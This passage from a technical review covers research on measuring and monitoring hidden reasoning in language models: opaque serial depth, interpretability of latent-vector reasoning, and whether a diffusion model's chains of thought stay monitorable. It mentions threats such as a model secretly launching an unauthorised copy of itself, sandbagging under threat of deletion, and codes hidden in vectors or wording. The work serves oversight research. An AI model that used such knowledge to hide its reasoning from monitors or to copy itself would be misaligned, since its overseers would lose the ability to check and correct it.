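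A continuous chain of thought feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input, with no token in between. If nobody can read the vectors, each reasoning step adds the depth of another full pass. A thousand steps in a model like Gemma 3 1B would give a depth of about 4.5 million, nearly 400 times that of the 27B model. With an unreadable memory, the depth has no limit because the model can retrieve a stored vector, work on it and store it again any number of times.

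### Which text counts as readable

These results depend heavily on which nodes count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that decision to the user. They suggest tests such as checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone, and whether the model performs as well after someone paraphrases the node's text. A paraphrase would destroy a code hidden in the exact wording.

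In September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a fixed rule that developers can apply before they train a model. The full version is by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Under this rule, a point in the computation counts as readable if it meets four conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
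- The model uses only tokens that got their meaning from that pre-training, apart from a few with a defined function, such as marking the end of a text.
- Developers haven't changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data.
- Training doesn't pass gradients back through the tokens.

The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could train a model to translate its activations into paragraphs of English, translate them back and continue computing. Every intermediate state would be in English, but the words could become an arbitrary code for the activations, so the rule classifies such a model as opaque.

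The two groups disagree about models that feed back a weighted mixture of possible tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the mixtures interpretable because they still consist of tokens and the models' training is unchanged, while Sheffield and colleagues consider them opaque because the model never encountered such mixtures in pre-training. For a model that takes 1,000 reasoning steps, this decision changes the measured depth by a factor of 1,000.

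Redwood's circuits also use more powerful gates. A gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit can have up to $10^{26}$ of them. A single gate can multiply two activations by their weights, add the results and apply any activation function. With these gates and some further shortcuts, the depth of Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

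$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the number of activations per token, $S$ the length of the text in tokens and $\lceil\;\rceil$ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$. Doubling the activations per token adds 240, while doubling the layers adds another 5,160.

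No open-weight model that reasons in a chain of thought had a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that, though they can't check. Depth has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double only every three to four years. But a switch to latent reasoning could increase depth a thousandfold at once.

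#### Loops and recurrence

A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so running the whole stack $k$ times multiplies its depth by $k$. But in one proposed variant, the first run on a new token can use results from later runs on earlier tokens. The longest opaque path then grows with the length of the text, so limiting the number of runs per token is not enough to limit opaque depth.

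Recurrence can also add less depth than it seems to. Mamba, a type of recurrent language model, updates its memory with linear steps. In simplified form, each step is $h_t = a_th_{t-1} + b_t$, where $h_t$ is the memory after token $t$, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the input but not on the memory. Two steps in a row give

$$h_2 = a_2a_1h_0 + (a_2b_1 + b_2),$$

which has the same form as one step. A circuit can therefore combine the updates in pairs, just as it can combine shuffles, and the added depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. This is the same effect that makes a hundred linear layers collapse into one. A non-linear function around each update would generally prevent it.

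#### Cases the measure gets wrong

Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition. Each of the model's 61 layers runs two normalisation procedures of 100 steps each, which add 12,200 steps in total. These procedures handle only 16 numbers at a time and have no learned parameters, so they can't plausibly perform any hidden reasoning. Without them, the longest path is 25% shorter.

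Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is harder to judge. It uses a form of linear recurrence that makes it deeper than an ordinary transformer of its size. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat concerning, but probably less concerning than reaching the same depth by stacking more layers.

The measure can also miss a dangerous change. If a group of deeply recurrent agents switched from exchanging text to exchanging vectors, far more computation could happen without passing through text, but the longest path might hardly change. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total number of operations in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

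### How much the number can tell an auditor

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so all these figures are upper bounds. A low bound proves that the network's output doesn't require a longer chain of steps, but a high bound may only mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit. For example, the bound of 9 for the small example network is loose. With its weights fixed, the network is a piecewise linear function of one number, which the definition allows as a single gate, so its exact depth is 1. Large networks can't be reduced to one gate this way, because no gate can take in thousands of inputs at once.

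Bounds from different methods can differ for trivial reasons. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives Gemma 3 models depths about 28% higher than the calculations by hand, partly because it counts adding a bias as a separate step. They also used it to suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, are shallower than ordinary ones, but their comparison is weak evidence for this. Their example had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also had fewer layers (28 instead of 48), and its depth was calculated for a shorter text (512 tokens instead of 128,000).

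Redwood's measure also doesn't reflect most of what happens after pre-training. Reinforcement learning could turn a model's chain of thought into gibberish without changing the measured depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want developers to be able to calculate depth in advance, and they recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability. For unusual designs, the classification of intermediate states can affect the result more than anything else. According to Engels and colleagues, DiffusionGemma is either 1.1 times or roughly 48 times as deep as a comparable model, depending on that classification.

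Even an exact measure of depth would show only how much hidden reasoning a model could do, not how much it does. Several studies suggest that language models leave much of this capacity unused. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on how the model processed later tokens. They also found no sign that more layers were used for questions with more steps. Most of their experiments used only ten maths problems.

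In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked for the layer at which models stop building new features and mostly refine a prediction. In a 64-layer Qwen2.5 model, by one measure, this was layer 43 for sentence completion and competition maths, and layer 46 for school maths. Extra training on long chains of thought made no clear difference either. Hu and colleagues admit that some of their measures are unstable. For one small model, the estimate was layer 20 for sentence completion, 24 for competition maths and 1 for school maths.

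These findings may not hold for newer models or other kinds of training. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models that were trained further on a task about relationships. The models whose further training was least constrained used more layers to combine information when the problems were harder. So even if an audit finds that a model leaves some of its depth unused, the model may start using it after more training.

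The shuffling experiment more clearly separates how much opaque serial computation a model has room for from how much it uses. Tirosh and colleagues also trained two models with the same feedback design, and therefore the same opaque depth, on the outputs of different teachers. The model that learned from a recurrent teacher solved 96% of problems with 32 shuffles, twice the length of the longest list in its training. The model that learned from an ordinary transformer solved only half of the problems with 16 shuffles and failed on longer lists.

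It is also unclear how much depth a harmful plan would require. Sheffield and colleagues expect projects such as secretly starting an unauthorised copy of a model to require long chains of reasoning, which a shallow model would have to write down. But they acknowledge that a model could do some harmful things with very little hidden reasoning.

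## Reading models that reason without words

Opaque serial depth measures how much a model could compute without writing anything down. Researchers have to read the model's activations to find out what it computes. They have mainly practised this on small latent reasoning models, which replace a written chain of thought with a series of vectors.

### Four ways to pass vectors back

In an ordinary language model, the top layer produces a vector called the hidden state, and the program turns it into a token. Coconut skips the token. It uses the hidden state directly as the next input, in the place where the token's embedding (the vector that represents it) would normally go:

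$$e_{t+1} = h_t.$$

After a fixed number of such steps, usually six, the model returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

Coconut models first learn from written solutions. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) replaced another written step with a vector every five epochs (passes through the training data), until there were six vectors. Standard Coconut training doesn't specify what the vectors should contain, because it scores only the text that follows them.

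CODI uses six vectors from the start. A single model learns to solve each problem twice, once as a teacher that writes out its reasoning and once as a student that has only the vectors. Training also pushes the student's activations just before the answer to match the teacher's, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe explain in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). CODI passes each hidden state through a small extra network before using it as the next input.

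Huginn is a looped, or recurrent-depth, model with 3.5 billion parameters. Before each token, it runs the same block of layers repeatedly, and then a final group of layers, the coda, turns the result into a prediction. Huginn did not learn by compressing written chains of thought. Newer models also use loops. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) mention Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times per token.

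The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, which feeds back the hidden state along with the token, combines them into its next input as follows:

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, $e_t$ is the embedding of the token just written, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. If the transformed hidden state is (2, −1, 4) and the token gives (0.5, 1, 0), the next input is (1, −1, 0). The hidden state supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each number gets through.

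Training such a model one token at a time would be very slow. Wang and colleagues instead run a whole text through the network in parallel, shift every hidden state one place to the right, combine it with the token there, and run the text again. The states settle within three passes, and three quarters of the training uses only ordinary single passes.

The feedback adds less than 1% to the computation per token and improves performance. With 1 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens of training text, a full-bandwidth model solved 71.0% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An ordinary model solved 68.4% with the same amount of text and 70.1% with a trillion tokens. (The full-bandwidth model needed 28% more training computation than an ordinary model on the same text.)

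The design also makes a run harder to replay, because the activations depend on a hidden state that can't be recovered from the finished text alone. An auditor can repeat the run token by token, or approximate it with parallel passes. In a test on four answers averaging 420 tokens, three parallel passes gave the same most likely next token as the token-by-token run 99.88% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder and suggest that future monitors could probe the hidden states directly.

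### Finding the sums in the vectors

Standard tools worked fairly well on a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model. Researchers gave it 1,000 three-step arithmetic problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens decoded the third vector as 8 and the fifth as 16, but most of the other vectors were hard to interpret.

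The researchers then used patching to test whether the model needed these values. They replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate value and fell if they had different ones. Replacing the fifth vector also sometimes produced the answer that the new value implied, and did so much more often than substituting a random vector.

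The vectors held only part of the calculation, though, and the model evidently worked out some of the answer directly from the question. When the researchers averaged away the specific numbers in the question, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the vectors raised accuracy to only about 20%, compared with 55% normally.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested more models, training Coconut and CODI versions of both GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the vectors. Latent reasoning models had seemed to do better on these puzzles than models that answer immediately, but the latent reasoning models had also trained on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could use latent reasoning or answer immediately with the same weights. The advantage of latent reasoning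 disappeared for Coconut and was at most 0.4 percentage points for CODI.

On school maths the vectors did matter, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning in them. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The intermediate results are 30 and 40, and the answer is 70. All three numbers appeared in the right order among the ten top-ranked tokens for the vectors. When the researchers allowed solutions to use numbers from the question, they found a complete correct solution in 93% of the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, and in 65% to 71% for the other three models. Solutions taken from unrelated problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the method wasn't simply finding any solution it was used to look for.

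This search requires a known solution, which an auditor usually won't have. Another method takes the top-ranked number at each vector, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests them by changing the question. If a vector holds the result of 10 × 3 = 30, changing the number of crosswords from 3 to 6 should change the decoded number to 60. The researchers tried three such changes per step. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they verified a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when at least one change per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three did.

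The rate was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers. A missing chain is therefore a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, but the method explains wrong answers least, and these most need explaining. Changing the question shows only that a vector changes with the calculation. Showing that the answer depends on the vector requires patching, as in the CODI experiment.

Evidence on Huginn is much thinner. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* reports a 30-hour project that decoded Huginn's state after each loop. The ordinary logit lens produced little readable output, but running the state through the coda first worked better. For 732 + 359, the prediction for the third digit changed from 0 to the correct 9 at the 23rd of 32 loops. This shows the answer improving as the model loops, but not how the model adds. The project included no patching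 or other causal tests.

### The same patterns without the feedback

Coconut's developers proposed that its vectors represent several lines of reasoning at once, and they examined this using a set of logic puzzles called ProsQA. In one example, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A breadth-first search would consider everything one link from "dax" (wug and zug), then everything two links away. The decoded vectors seemed to follow this pattern.

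In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) built a control, the pause model, to test whether feeding hidden states back was responsible. They trained it on Coconut's schedule but replaced the hidden states with learned vectors that were the same for every question. The model could compute at these extra positions, but nothing returned from the top layer to the bottom.

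The pause model showed the same search pattern as Coconut. A Coconut model trained with its stages partly mixed up kept the feedback but showed the opposite pattern, with the probability of the right categories falling as depth increased. On school maths, the pause model's extra positions decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's vectors did.

The decoded numbers could still be real intermediate results. GPT-2 without this training showed almost none of them, so the lens alone doesn't create them. The pause model may well calculate them within its layers, but finding them is not evidence that a model reasons by feeding vectors back.

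Aswal and colleagues also removed the extra positions altogether. The table gives the accuracy of the GPT-2 models with and without them.

| Model | ProsQA, with | ProsQA, without | Maths, with | Maths, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages mixed up | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

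Coconut and CODI needed their vectors for maths but not for ProsQA, which agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's findings. The Coconut model with mixed-up stages did better at maths without its vectors, so vectors can influence a model's answers by making them worse.

A model can also respond to vectors it doesn't need. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each vector that most affected the model's error. On ProsQA, removing those directions left accuracy intact, but amplifying them by up to 100 times changed many of Coconut's answers. They conclude that a vector's influence is a matter of degree, but they caution that such interventions can push a model outside its normal range.

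### Several options at once?

If one vector can hold several candidate steps, decoding only its top token would miss the others. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) looked for such vectors in three kinds of model.

The first method tested was Soft Thinking, which feeds a weighted mixture of tokens back into the model and needs no extra training. In the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B, the mixtures were already nearly single tokens. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about the same as a mixture of 96% one token and 4% another. Replacing a mixture with its top token hardly changed the activations (average cosine similarity 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). Whether such mixtures count as readable when measuring opaque depth is disputed, but treating them as readable loses little in this model, at least.

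The next model was a GPT-2 that had learned Coconut reasoning after ordinary pre-training. It solved 99.0% of ProsQA puzzles with its vectors and 96.6% without them. The final answer was already the leading candidate at the first step, and there was no sign of a search.

Only small models that learned Coconut reasoning from scratch seemed to hold several options at once. In a two-layer model trained on a simplified ProsQA, the reasoning vectors gave most weight to the correct next step and some to the wrong neighbours. The model's accuracy was 94.5% with the vectors and 13.8% without them. A twelve-layer model scored 61.6% with the vectors and 63.0% without them, so it had apparently found a shortcut that didn't need them.

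Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pre-training on text causes models to settle on one token in their last layers. When they fed equal mixtures of tokens into Qwen2-1.5B, the uncertainty collapsed near the output, but it survived in a copy with random weights. This makes auditing slightly easier, because auditors don't have to separate many options in a vector that holds only one. The model could still hold several options at a more abstract level, such as competing strategies, which a list of tokens might not reveal.

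### Steering the answer, and losing control of it

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), they argue that latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written steps, and that the early vectors matter most. They worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

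The causal evidence that the model relies on these vectors is weaker. Removing all the vectors changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping only the first changed 8.7%. Small edits to an early vector, in the direction that made the correct answer more likely, changed 24.1% of answers. These edits show that the vectors can steer the output, but not that the model normally relies on them. Transplanting all the vectors from one problem into another changed 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%.

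Chang and colleagues also used their findings to improve accuracy without retraining. One method moves the vectors towards the activations that a written solution would produce. For CODI on Qwen3-8B, it raised the GSM8K score from 62.1% to 63.5%. Across all methods, models and maths tests, gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 62% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The comparison has less error because both scores come from the same questions, and every reported change was positive, but the effect is small.

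Jin and colleagues examined how much models rely on the required reasoning as training progresses. They changed one link in each of a set of ProsQA puzzles to reverse the correct answer. In the example above, "Every wug is a blicket" might become "Every wug is a gorple". They counted how often a model that had solved the original puzzle switched to the new correct answer. They used a search algorithm to verify the 405 pairs of puzzles.

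A GPT-2 model that wrote out its reasoning switched in 72.5% of cases, compared with 16.6% for Coconut and 3.8% for CODI. During training, as Coconut moved to its third latent stage, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% but its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. CODI was barely responsive from the start.

In a check late in training, these models' accuracy was 96.8% on puzzles edited to preserve the answer and 20.9% on puzzles edited to reverse it, so editing alone does not explain the errors. Delaying the third latent stage by six epochs also delayed the drop, which suggests that replacing written steps caused it.

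Jin and colleagues trained Coconut models on two versions of the same maths problems and replaced the models' vectors with noise. As training went on, the noise had less and less effect when a model had to choose between two answers, but more and more when it had to produce the number itself. An auditor who tests latent reasoning only with multiple-choice questions could therefore underestimate how much a model uses it.

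Jin and colleagues increased responsiveness by training each vector to predict the first token of the result of the step it replaced. By the end of training, responsiveness had risen from 10% to 30% with no loss of accuracy. Adding some practice on written steps gave 96% accuracy and 28% responsiveness. Both results were better than with standard training, but responsiveness was still far below that of the model that wrote its reasoning down. They tested these changes on only one small model and one task.

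### Turning activations into text

The logit lens gives at most a ranked list of tokens for each vector. Two newer tools produce sentences instead.

A natural language autoencoder uses two language models. One receives an activation $x$ and writes a description. The other sees only the description and produces a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which researchers can measure as

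$$1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and the sums run over many examples. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The tool is like a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in the middle instead of a list of features.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations and a question in ordinary words as input. Researchers insert an activation where a token's embedding would normally go and ask, for example, what number the model being studied is working with. The oracle learns from examples with known answers.

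Fluent text is easy to believe, so both tools need stricter checks than a list of tokens does. The autoencoder's two models could score well by using the exact wording of a description as a private code, since 100 tokens of up to 18 bits each can hold up to 1,800 bits. If paraphrasing the description makes the reconstruction much worse, the information was in the wording rather than the plain meaning. A false detail may also barely affect the score, so a description that scores well can still contain false statements.

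An oracle can make the same error as the non-linear probe that computed XOR by itself. If a vector contains 3 and 5, the oracle might add them and output 8, even though the model never added them. It might also produce a likely answer based on the question. Researchers can test for this by giving the oracle an activation from an unrelated problem. They can also run it on a control such as the pause model.

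Patching is again the most direct test. Suppose the oracle decodes the fifth vector in the team problem as 16. A researcher could replace it with a vector that the oracle decodes as 20, taken from another problem. If the oracle is right and the model relies on that value, the model's answer should move from 24 towards 8 + 20 = 28. If the answer doesn't change, the oracle may be wrong, or the model may be taking the value from elsewhere.

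### Larger models and other kinds of training

The clearest readings so far come from Coconut and CODI, which both learn from written solutions. Their vectors replace human-readable steps, so it isn't surprising to find the numbers from those steps in the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their own results may be an artefact of this training. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers would not train a model to keep its vectors close to words.

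Early evidence suggests that model size may affect how often the reasoning can be verified. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Llama 3.2 1B, the share of Coconut answers with verified reasoning fell by up to 49 points, while the share for CODI changed by no more than 8. Their larger Coconut model also scored 35.7%, compared with a published result of 45.3% for the same design, so poor training may explain part of the drop.

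The tasks were also unusually easy to check because their correct intermediate values were known. Verification only worked for problems with distinct numbers that each fit in a single token, which left 460 test problems. When a model is deciding whether to mislead a user, there are no known correct intermediate values, so an oracle would also lack reliable training examples. An autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so it may be easier to adapt to an unfamiliar model, but its descriptions would be harder to verify.

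Longer reasoning would be harder to read. If a tool reads each vector correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six vectors right in 94% of cases. With 1,000 vectors, it would get them all right less than once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor might not need to read every step, but would have to know which ones matter.

The full-bandwidth transformer is in some ways easier to interpret than a model that reasons only in vectors, because it keeps writing tokens and feeds back the top-layer vector, which training has shaped to predict the next word. But Xiong and colleagues found in November 2026 that the top layer isn't the best one to feed back. In their design, each layer receives the outputs of deeper layers at the previous token, which raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on 17 benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%. Much of the benefit came from intermediate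 layers, whose contents are further from words and harder for the logit lens to decode.

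## Text diffusion models, which combine random sampling with hidden vectors

A text diffusion model writes by repeatedly revising a whole block of initially random tokens. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released with open weights in June 2026, passes vectors from one revision to the next, much as latent reasoning models do. It also makes hundreds of random draws per revision, so it has both properties that could make a model hard to understand.

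The design is meant to generate text faster. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an average speed of about 1,500 tokens per second for a single user on one Nvidia H100. Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model that DiffusionGemma started from, generates 303 tokens per second even with a method for drafting several tokens ahead. But DiffusionGemma is less accurate. It scores 69.1% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, while Gemma 4 scores 88.3%.

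### From random tokens to text

The model first reads the prompt and stores the resulting activations. The program then fills a block of 256 positions with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000. Each position also has a self-conditioning vector, which starts at zero. The program then repeats these steps up to 48 times:

1. The network processes all 256 positions in one forward pass. Each position can attend to the prompt and to every other position in the block, including later ones.
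2. The program divides the logits by a temperature and turns them into probabilities.
3. It draws a candidate token for each position.
4. It keeps the candidates where the model is most certain and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
5. It computes a new self-conditioning vector for each position from the probabilities in step 2.

The temperature starts at 0.8 and would reach 0.4 after all 48 steps. A lower temperature favours the most likely token more strongly. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, it is 3.5 times as likely to be sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and 12 times as likely at 0.4.

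In step 4, the program ranks positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and accepts them one by one, starting with the most certain. It stops once the entropies of the accepted positions add up to more than 0.1 nats. A position with 99% on one token and 1% on another has an entropy of 0.056 nats, so the program could accept only two such positions. If every position had an entropy of 0.005 nats, it could accept 21. The program ranks all the positions again at the next step, so acceptance isn't final.

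The self-conditioning vector for position $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\,E_v,$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position and $E_v$ is the token's embedding. If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, the vector is $0.6E_9 + 0.4E_8$. At the next step, a small network transforms this vector and the model adds the result to the embedding of whatever token now occupies the position. Where that token is random, the vector is the only direct record of what the model predicted there.

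The process ends early if the average entropy falls below 0.005 and the most likely tokens stay the same for two steps in a row. This takes about 12 steps on average. The program then outputs the most likely token at each position, and the finished block becomes part of the context for the next one. The model generates the tokens within a block in parallel and the blocks from left to right, as vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) explains.

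Unlike with an ordinary language model, an auditor can't reconstruct these steps from the finished text. But the vectors depend only on the weights, the prompt and the tokens in the block, so an auditor who has the weights, the prompt and a log of the block at every step can recompute them, apart from rounding errors. At 18 bits per token, a log of 12 steps is about 7 kilobytes.

### Two answers for the hidden depth

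Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind audited the model when it came out. They started by automatically calculating its opaque serial depth for a text of 256,000 tokens. This depth is the length of the longest chain of computation without a readable intermediate step.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between steps | 23,571 |
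| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma is therefore either 1.1 or 28.6 times as deep as Gemma 4. The 28.6 estimate assumes that the model uses all 48 steps. With the usual 12 to 16, the depth would be about a third as large. Counting the steps alone gives a rougher figure of 48. All three figures include a sorting operation that only makes the software faster and can't contribute to reasoning.

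A text diffusion model passes a block of tokens and a set of vectors from each step to the next. We can read the tokens, so how interpretable the model is depends on how well we can interpret the vectors.

#### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

Engels and colleagues tested whether the model needs anything in the vectors beyond a few likely tokens. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. If the probabilities were 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02, with 0.03 spread across other tokens, a 3% threshold would keep the first three. The other 0.05 would be distributed evenly, so it would no longer show which tokens it came from.

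They made this change at every position and every step, then tested the model on coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Keeping only the top eight tokens, or only the tokens with a probability above 3%, was enough to match the unmodified model. Stricter limits tended to lower the scores, so the model makes some use of the second and third most probable tokens.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't need a private code spread across thousands of unlikely tokens. But the result is an average over benchmarks, so the restriction could still fail on particular problems. The restricted vectors also contain the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, which could in principle carry information that a list of tokens would not show.

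#### What the tokens were

A short list of tokens is only useful to an auditor if the tokens make sense. Engels and colleagues had the model answer 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with up to 1,024 tokens per answer. At each of the 48 steps, they sorted the leading tokens into five groups:

- the token that ended up at that position
- a token that ended up within ten positions of it
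- a token similar in meaning to the final one
- a token similar in meaning to a nearby one
- anything else, which they treated as uninterpretable.

With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first four groups even at the earliest steps. Most were guesses at the final text, sometimes slightly out of place. The groups are broad, because "similar" means any of the 50 nearest tokens in another Gemma model's embeddings. Still, 21 positions with 51 tokens each cover at most 1,071 tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary, so arbitrary tokens would rarely qualify, though common words and punctuation would match more easily.

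The top-eight version left many more tokens unexplained, especially at late steps. By then the model often gives nearly all the probability to one token, and the other seven are just the next most probable. They are probably noise, but the test that kept them can't show that the model ignores them. The 3% threshold avoids most of this problem by dropping them, without reducing performance.

On this evidence, the lower depth estimate is more reasonable for DiffusionGemma. The vectors would probably still count as opaque under Redwood Research's rule because they mix tokens, but the rule doesn't take into account experiments on a finished model.

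### Whether a monitor can still catch things

Engels and colleagues also compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on a public set of monitorability tests that Guan and colleagues released in 2025. In many of these tests, the experimenters add something to the prompt, such as a hint at an answer, and a second model has to detect its influence from the response.

The tests use a score called g-mean². In its simple form, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, it is

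$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR},$$

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. (The name comes from squaring the geometric mean of the two.) Suppose 10 responses out of 100 involve cheating, and the monitor flags 8 of them along with 9 of the 90 honest ones. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything would be right 90% of the time but score 0. One that flags half of all responses at random would score 0.25.

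Tests with hints need a correction, because a model may give the hinted answer for other reasons. Suppose it gives that answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. The hint then accounts for about 40 of the 60. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, the corrected rate is 30/40, or 75%. This assumes that the hint caused all 30 flagged answers. If 20 of the flags were instead on the 20 answers it didn't cause, the monitor caught only 10 of the 40, or 25%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the corrected rate is therefore an upper bound, and that collecting more samples may not narrow the range of possible rates.

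DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores, but the comparison covers only six of the 12 tests. Engels and colleagues dropped five because at least one model hardly reacted to the change in the prompt, and a sixth because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The dropped tests include one for deliberately poor answers under threat of deletion and one for lying about an impossible task. The similarity therefore applies mainly to hints, one kind of pressure from a user's opinion, and whether the text names the theorems a problem requires.

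#### Shorter reasoning

DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter than Gemma 4's on every test. Developers can't set the length of either model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't correct for this difference. Guan and colleagues had found longer reasoning easier to monitor, so the shorter chains should have made DiffusionGemma harder to monitor.

The effect may be small. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used three methods to train ordinary models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to reason more briefly. A monitor could still tell when a model had adapted its answer to a user's views, and its score never fell by more than 0.08, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. When medical questions contained misleading cues, most drops were 0.1 or less, but the strictest length limit lowered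 the score for one model from 0.87 to 0.62.

On seven capability benchmarks, DiffusionGemma's outputs averaged 4,001 tokens, 44% fewer than Gemma 4's 7,207. If the results for ordinary models carry over, shortening outputs this much would usually reduce monitorability only slightly. But it could make the reasoning less useful for predicting a model's answers to related questions. This happened in 11 of 15 cases when Lewis-Lim and colleagues shortened models' reasoning, mostly because the answers became less consistent.

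#### Many blocks in a row

The other confounder, which is harder to dismiss, is that DiffusionGemma writes its output in blocks, one after another. An output of 4,001 tokens fills about 16 blocks, so a monitor sees a long text in which each part builds on finished earlier parts, as in an ordinary chain of thought. Nobody has measured monitorability for reasoning that fits in one block, where the unusual computation happens. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suspect that the model sometimes reasons in ways its text doesn't reveal.

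### Reasoning that runs backwards

To see what happens inside a block, Engels and colleagues displayed the most likely tokens at every position after each step. The model often roughly predicted the end of the text before its predictions for the beginning had settled. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted padding (empty space after the end of the text) for every position beyond 55 at the first step. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

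#### An answer that changes after the reasoning

In another example, they asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. An ordinary model without a chain of thought would have to commit to a number before writing any reasoning. After four steps, DiffusionGemma's leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the square roots of the two limits, and the answer changed to 8. (The squares of 21 to 28 lie strictly between the limits. Counting 400 itself would give 9.)

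The technical report gives a similar example, in which the models had to solve $7 \times (\sqrt{111 + 10} - 3) - 9^2$ and give the answer first. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation, found −25 and corrected itself in the text. DiffusionGemma's answer changed from −1 to −15 to −25 within five steps, and its finished text contained only −25.

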